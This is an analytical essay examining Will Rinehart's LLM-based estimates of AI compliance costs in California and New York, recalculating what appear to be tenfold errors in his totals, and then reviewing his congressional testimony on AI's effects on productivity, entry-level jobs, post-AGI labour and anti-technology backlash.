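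Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University produced the official estimate. They assumed that risk assessments would take each firm 120 hours in the first year at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per firm. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but the economists did not know how many would need a risk assessment, so they averaged three scenarios (25, 50 and 100 percent) and arrived at a first-year total of $207 million. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

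Rinehart suspected that the hours were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate them. He did the same for a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the government every quarter.

| Hours per firm | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
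|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| ADMT rules, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that the LLMs "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", which was true for the later years but not for the first. ChatGPT's first-year estimates were below the official figure for the federal rule, mostly below it for ADMT, and on both sides of it for risk assessments. Six months later, Rinehart wrote of these results that the LLMs had usually been close to the official first-year estimates.

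Another weakness of the federal comparison is that it depends on how many companies report. The Commerce Department estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected between zero and 15 of them to report. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, the official figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

He had good reasons to distrust official numbers. The ADMT hours came from the economists' "own understanding" of the rules, and he cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office found large errors in federal estimates of paperwork. But those errors went both ways, so they don't show that official estimates are generally too low. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

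### The ten-year totals

Rinehart next turned the hours into a discounted regulatory cost, which is the sum of ten years of costs with later years discounted by 2 percent a year. In the official risk-assessment figures, the first year costs $207 million and each of the nine later years costs $31 million to $62 million, so the total before discounting is $486 million to $765 million. Discounting lowers it to roughly $450 million to $700 million, but Rinehart's figure is $4.4 billion to $7 billion.

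His $7 billion total cannot be right given his own inputs. It would average $700 million a year, more than three times the first year's cost, even though every later year is supposed to cost less than a third as much as the first. His other totals are too large by the same factor.

| Ten-year cost in California | As published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official average | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.45–0.7 billion |
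| Risk assessments, every covered firm | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.8–1.2 billion |
| Risk assessments, Claude and Grok hours | $47.3–74.1 billion | $4.7–7.3 billion |
| ADMT rules, official average | $18–28 billion | $1.8–2.8 billion |
| ADMT rules, every covered firm | $31–49 billion | $3.1–4.8 billion |

He mentions no assumption that would explain the difference, and AEI's copy of the article has no correction. He may have added up the ten years and then multiplied by ten again, which would produce almost exactly these numbers.

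An error that affects every total equally does not change the ratios between them, but Rinehart's main ratio compares totals based on different compliance rates. He wrote that Claude and Grok projected risk-assessment costs ten times higher than California's. The LLM total is based on all 52,326 firms complying, and the official total is based on an average of 58 percent complying. With full compliance in both, the gap is about sixfold. Grok's highest ADMT total, which he described as more than six times the official upper bound, is about 3.6 times the official figure for full compliance.

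Most of the sixfold gap comes from the later years, which account for about three-quarters of the cost that Claude and Grok projected for risk assessments. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much work remains once a firm has set up its forms and procedures.

Rinehart prefers the totals that assume full compliance and official wages because, he argues, all covered businesses will eventually have to comply. The final California rules make this unlikely for ADMT. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover a business if a qualified person reviews each result and has the authority to change it. The totals for full compliance are therefore better understood as an upper limit.

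### RAISE and AB 1018

Rinehart used the same method in his City Journal article on New York's RAISE Act. The LLMs' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. He took the width of these ranges as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be. But even the highest estimate is small for the companies affected. At $250 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $700,000, excluding auditors' fees. That is 0.7 percent of the $100 million it costs to train the cheapest covered model.

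*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a published Claude chat, shows how unreliable such numbers can be. Playing a compliance officer at a frontier company, Claude listed hours for eight tasks and gave a total of 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year, but the eight items add up to only 800 to 1,115. The chat does not mention Rinehart, but its range has the same maximum as his.

In September 2025, Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) applied the method to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that went well beyond the privacy rules. Developers would have had to assess each system every year and, from 2030, pay for outside audits. Deployers would have had to disclose the system, offer a human alternative in most cases and hear appeals. The definition was so broad that the State Water Board warned it could cover Excel workbooks. (Colorado's new law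 exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis.)

This time Rinehart used four LLMs, adding Gemini, and left the wage assumptions to each model. Gemini's were $150 to $250 an hour and Grok's were $65 to $70, although Grok's breakdown of staff and pay works out at about $80. The ten-year costs per firm ran from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13.4-fold spread, with most between $2 million and $6 million. Part of that spread is legitimate because the lowest figure is for a deployer and the highest for a developer, which had different duties.

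The ten-year totals seem to contain the tenfold error too. The highest first-year cost in the article is $132,000, from Claude's estimate for developers. Even if each of the next nine years cost twice that, the total would be $2.5 million, well short of $8.3 million. Dividing $8.3 million by ten gives $830,000, which is consistent with the first-year costs. With the same correction, most firms would pay $200,000 to $600,000 over the decade. That is still a substantial expense for a small business, but it changes Rinehart's example of a community bank that gives up automated credit scoring because compliance costs $3 million. At $300,000 over ten years, the bank would pay about $30,000 a year and might well keep the software.

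To estimate the cost to the whole economy, he asked the LLMs which industries the bill would cover and multiplied the cost per firm by the number of California businesses in those industries. Even when he assumed that only 5 percent would have to comply, the total ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars. At $2 million to $6 million per business, a total of $1 trillion would require 167,000 to 500,000 businesses to pay. If those are 5 percent of the businesses in the affected industries, the industries must contain 3.3 million to 10 million businesses, in a state of about 39 million people. He charged some industries for both developers' and deployers' duties, which could roughly halve these numbers, but they would still far exceed the 52,326 businesses that California's privacy law covers. If each of those paid $6 million, the total would be $314 billion, and correcting the error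 would reduce that to a tenth.

Rinehart put the figures in the trillions near the top of the article, but he called the totals rough and wrote that he didn't want to dwell on them. He warned that they were "sure to be higher than actual impact" because he had to match specific businesses to broad industry categories.

His best evidence against AB 1018 came from the state's fiscal analysis. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterwards. Costs across all state agencies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agencies have some reason to exaggerate the burden of a bill they would have to obey, but they know what systems they run. The legislature adjourned that September without passing the bill.

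### Checking the estimates against reality

Rinehart compared the economists' guesses about compliance hours with the LLMs' guesses. Nobody has yet checked either set against the accounts of a company that complied, so when they disagree, nobody can tell which is closer. The three LLMs' agreement on higher costs in later years is weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text, including complaints about regulation.

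The research that inspired Rinehart had a better test. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, had LLMs imitate them and measured how well the imitations matched the interviewees' attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart gave his LLMs a job title and the text of a rule. He could run a similar test by asking LLMs to estimate the cost of an older law and comparing the answers with what firms spent. California's ADMT rules start on January 1, 2027, so companies will soon have real figures for those too.

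*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimated cost of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system under the European Union's AI Act. That is near the corrected range for AB 1018, but the comparison is rough because the estimate concerns a different law and is also a forecast.

The method also leaves out benefits. Rinehart acknowledged that the costs "might" be justified but didn't try to find out whether they were. His preferred totals for risk assessments and ADMT together, once corrected, come to about $4 billion to $6 billion over ten years, a tenth of what he published. That is $10 to $15 a year for each Californian. Whether the rules are worth that much depends on how many wrongful rejections they prevent and how much harm each one does.

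He could reply that paperwork is only part of the cost, since some firms will abandon a useful product or never launch it. Estimates of compliance hours don't include such losses. Privacy law provides evidence of them. O'Keefe and Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite a working paper which found that Europe's privacy regulation drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store.

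### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation, expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. AI agents could track changes in the law, test systems, write reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. They cite as a precedent the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which set limits on carbon emissions from power plants. The plan never took effect, but later estimates of the cost of complying were much lower than the first ones, largely because renewable energy had become cheaper.

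This matters for Rinehart's estimates because much of the cost he found falls in later years, when AI will be more capable. An LLM with enough knowledge of a compliance officer's job to estimate the hours can probably do some of the work. The lower Claude and Grok figures for risk assessments are 400 hours at first and 150 a year afterwards. If AI halved the work in every year after the first, the ten-year cost would fall by nearly 40 percent.

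O'Keefe and Frazier accept that AI cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law or replace human input that a rule specifically demands. Colorado's right to human review requires such input. AI could prepare the file for the reviewer, but letting it make the decision would defeat the law's purpose.

They also propose "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a rule until software can handle compliance at an acceptable price. Small firms would benefit most, since they cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over large revenues. The drawback is that people would have no protection from any harm that occurs before compliance becomes cheap. The idea also comes late for Colorado, whose law takes effect in January whether or not the software is ready.

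## What AI does to work and the economy

Rinehart expects much of the delay in firms' adoption of AI to come from having to learn how to use it, though compliance costs may also slow adoption. He set out this view in two congressional testimonies. In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, he told the Joint Economic Committee in November 2025 that generative AI "is a skill equalizer", meaning that it helps weaker workers most. He was more cautious in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, telling the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that AI could also widen gaps between workers, and that large gains on single tasks often did not show up in firms' productivity or workers' pay.

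### Why the gains come slowly

Rinehart treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can change almost every industry, as steam power and electricity did. Such technologies can take decades to produce large gains. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the change took another twenty years to complete. A steam-powered factory had a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. The big gains from electricity came only when owners redesigned the whole layout. Many were reluctant because they would lose what they had learned about running the old layout, and the new one was only slightly better at first.

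In both testimonies, Rinehart dates the turning point to 1914–17 and credits regulatory changes that let firms experiment. His source, the economic historian Paul David, credits cheaper power. The rates of state-regulated utilities fell relative to other prices, and central power stations overtook the generators that factories ran for themselves. This history supports Rinehart's point about slow reorganisation, but not the suggestion that regulation had been slowing the adoption of electricity.

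Rinehart then argues that a job is a bundle of tasks. A truck driver also loads cargo, checks paperwork and talks to dispatchers, so automating one of these tasks changes the job but seldom eliminates it. The remaining tasks can become more valuable. Suppose a legal case takes 20 hours of drafting and 20 hours of other work, and AI cuts the drafting to 5 hours. A lawyer can then handle 60 percent more cases. If lower prices double the number of cases, the firm needs 25 percent more lawyers' hours, but if they raise it by only 30 percent, the firm needs about 19 percent fewer.

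### What the experiments found

Most of Rinehart's evidence on tasks comes from studies of customer support (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond), coding (Cui and colleagues), legal work (Schwarcz and colleagues) and professional writing (Noy and Zhang).

| Work | Design and sample | Average effect | AI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Staggered rollout to 5,179 agents | 14 percent more issues resolved per hour | Assistant using an early GPT model, 2020–21 |
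| Coding | Randomised trials at three companies, 4,867 developers | 26 percent more tasks completed | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 |
| Legal work | Randomised trial, 137 law students, six tasks | 50 to 130 percent higher productivity on five tasks | Early reasoning model and a legal research tool, 2024 |
| Writing | Online experiment, 453 college-educated workers | About 40 percent less time, 18 percent higher quality | ChatGPT, early 2023 |

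The coding average has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

The customer support study is the main source of the equalizer claim. Because agents received the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Novices and weaker agents resolved about 34 percent more issues per hour, while the most experienced hardly improved. If a novice had resolved two issues an hour and an expert three, the assistant would have cut the novice's shortfall from 33 percent to 11 percent. But the study only shows output becoming more equal among people who already have the same job. It does not show whether their pay converged, or whether the company would keep hiring as many of them.

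In June, Rinehart added a study of business consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On 18 tasks that the AI could handle, consultants who used it completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without it, and the weaker half gained most. On a managerial task the researchers chose because the AI handled it badly, consultants who used it were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the boundary between what the AI can and can't do well a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Rinehart concluded that AI narrows skill gaps inside the frontier and can widen them at its edge, where workers have to know when to distrust the answer.

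He presented this as recent work, and the journal version did appear in 2026. But the experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, and the researchers released their first paper that year, two years before he told Congress that AI was a skill equalizer. Newer models therefore explain little of his change of view. In his November testimony, he also mentioned a trial in which the more able students preparing for a debating competition gained more from AI. He left that trial out of his June testimony, although it fits his new conclusion better than his old one.

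Two studies he cites suggest other limits. Becker and colleagues at METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. That is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of nearly 1,000 high-school students. It improved their practice work, but once they lost access they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor mostly avoided this loss. Junior employees could face the same risk if AI does the work they would have learned from.

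### From tasks to firms

According to the Census Bureau figures in Rinehart's November testimony, 9.9 percent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from 3.7 percent two years earlier. The share was 29.9 percent in the information sector and 3 percent in construction. The survey counts each business equally, however many people it employs.

Using AI does not always bring measurable gains. In June, Rinehart cited a Danish study that surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment records. Chatbots had become common, yet the researchers found effects on pay and employment very close to zero in all 11 occupations they studied. Workers saved 2.8 percent of their time on average, or about an hour in a 40-hour week. By contrast, a European Investment Bank paper on more than 12,000 firms found that adopting AI raised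 labour productivity by 4 percent without reducing staff, and that workers at those firms earned more. As the history of electricity would suggest, firms that spent more on software and training gained more. Small firms saw no clear gain.

A large gain on one task can lead to a smaller gain in finished products. If writing code makes up 40 percent of the work behind a software release, doing it twice as fast yields only 25 percent more releases, because everything else takes as long as before. Even instant coding would yield only 67 percent more. For the same reason, the 26 percent coding result in the table doesn't mean a 26 percent gain in useful software.

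### Entry-level workers

Both testimonies describe a payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen as arguably the strongest evidence on young workers. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers rose by 6 to 9 percent. Young people's employment declined where AI mostly automates work, but not where it mostly assists workers. By June 2026, their employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed jobs, according to payroll records.

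This is puzzling if AI helps beginners most. Rinehart's explanation is that AI has made hiring worse. Applicants can now send tailored applications in bulk, and employers can post openings they are not committed to filling, so neither side can tell who is serious. Experienced workers get around this with portfolios, referrals and contacts, which beginners lack.

The theory is plausible but doesn't fit the payroll pattern very well. A flood of applications should hurt beginners in jobs where AI assists as well as in jobs it automates. The decline also remained after the researchers accounted for shocks that hit whole firms. A simpler explanation is that beginners often do the tasks AI does best, so an experienced employee with AI needs less help from beginners. Both explanations could be true.

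Economists still disagree about whether AI is responsible at all. Rinehart quotes Ryan Nunn of Yale's Budget Lab, who found "no strong evidence of impacts as of yet" in the data behind the monthly employment reports. He also cites Jed Kolko's warning that exposed occupations may differ in other ways, such as how much they over-hired during the pandemic. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, findings from current data are "necessarily weak signals about the future". A researcher on the payroll study, writing for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), had expected at most a minimal effect but revised that view because of the results. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026 and says AI may be part of the reason.

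### If AI could do almost every job

The argument from task bundles depends on people still doing some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. L Rudolf L dropped that assumption in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay supposes that AI can do the vast majority of paid work better, faster or cheaper than humans. It argues that money would then buy results directly, people's labour would give them little leverage, and society would have less incentive to care about them.

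Rinehart replied in a comment that these were "incredibly strict assumptions". Economists usually assume that replacing workers gets harder as it goes on, because firms automate the easiest tasks first. To him, the essay seemed to assume the opposite, and he asked what conditions would make that happen. He also cited the economist David Autor, who found that people spend more on services and other manual work as they grow richer, so automation in one part of the economy can raise demand for human workers in another. Rinehart conceded that artificial general intelligence would be "disruptive and labor replacing", and suggested thinking more about the period before it arrives.

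The answer to his question is that if machines can do every task and keep getting cheaper, few employers will pay a person more than the machine costs. Suppose a machine can provide an hour of home care for $5. Richer families will buy more care, but a human carer can charge more than $5 only to families who want a person. Autor's mechanism therefore protects wages only while machines cannot do the service work. Rinehart has conceded much of the long-run argument and is left disputing the transition.

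In June he made a more careful point, using Autor and Kausik's scenario in which workers receive a smaller share of a much larger economy. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while the workers' share falls from 60 to 40 percent, their income rises from 60 to 80. If their share falls to 20 percent instead, their income drops to 40.

How soon such a world might arrive also affects how much to trust the experiments. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and METR's programmers used tools from early 2025. Most of these systems gave suggestions or drafts to a person doing the job. Agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while the person sets the goal and checks the result. The experiments probably understate how much these agents speed up work, and a task that GPT-4 failed in 2023 may now be routine.

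The equalizer result is the riskiest to apply to newer AI systems, because a novice can follow a good suggestion, but judging a day's worth of an agent's work takes experience. Findings about organisations should hold for longer, since a better model does not by itself change how a company is organised.

### What Congress should do

In November, Rinehart told Congress to rely first on existing law, such as consumer protection and product liability. He also asked for a narrow federal law to override conflicting state rules on AI, and for pilot programmes and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under relaxed rules. In his June testimony, he made none of these requests and instead recommended better data and scenario planning, which means preparing for several possible futures and choosing in advance which indicators to watch. Labour statistics record whether someone has a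 job but not whether AI has changed it, so he wants to link university, workforce and job-posting records to track how ideas and skills move into firms.

These requests make sense for someone who thinks the evidence is unclear. But while Rinehart said that each scenario implies a different policy, he didn't address the harder question of what Congress should do if entry-level jobs keep disappearing. The following month, more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on the disruption.

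Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, testified at the same June hearing and worried most about debt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, and companies were borrowing more of the money, some of it through arrangements that keep the debt off their balance sheets. She cited the consultancy Bain's estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030. Yet nearly 40 percent of companies told Bain that AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected, and Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months.

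Myers West warned that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. By her figure, consumer spending falls by $35 billion for every $1 trillion the stock market loses, so a $20 trillion fall in share values would cut spending by about $700 billion. She wanted Congress to investigate how the industry finances itself and to stop federal support that she considers a bailout. Her evidence on jobs is weaker. Employers attributed 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, about 5 percent of that year's total, but she acknowledged that firms have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

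Rinehart rejected the idea that the data centre boom is fake, because every answer an AI model gives uses real computing power and demand is growing. But he also wrote that if firms adopt AI slowly, "compute gets built before enough valuable uses are ready". That is close to her worry, and the history he describes adds to it, because electricity took about thirty years to overtake steam and few lenders would wait that long.

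### The Luddites and the law

Rinehart told the senators that people experience economic change through job security and the fear that a few firms are capturing the gains. He had written about the violent extreme of that fear in April, in the Washington Post op-ed *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* (2026). It begins with the attacks on the homes of Altman and the Indianapolis councilman, and adds that angry crowds had vandalised driverless taxis. Its headline continues "But this isn't the Luddites' era". A week later, when he launched AI Policy Hub, Rinehart explained the difference by saying that Americans have lawful channels that the Luddites lacked.

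The history mostly supports him. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Luddites first sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and some turned to violence only after these efforts repeatedly failed. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) describes how the British state responded by sending in the army and making machine-breaking punishable by death. Americans today can vote, and Futurism reported in April that voters in a small Missouri town had removed half their city council over a $6 billion data centre.

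But people have to believe that the channels work. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center finds that anti-technology violence tends to follow when people perceive institutions as closed to them, even if those institutions are legally open. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026), Abrams argues that the perceived influence of large technology companies has damaged trust in the government's ability to regulate them. The journalist Brian Merchant sees the conflict as a struggle over power at work. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he describes employers using new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers, which voting in city council elections does little to change.

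Rinehart's own proposals would also narrow the channels he points to. The ten-year moratorium he backed in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI, and the federal override he requested that November would also limit state regulation. Opponents could still appeal to Congress, but they would lose much of their chance to win in their own states.
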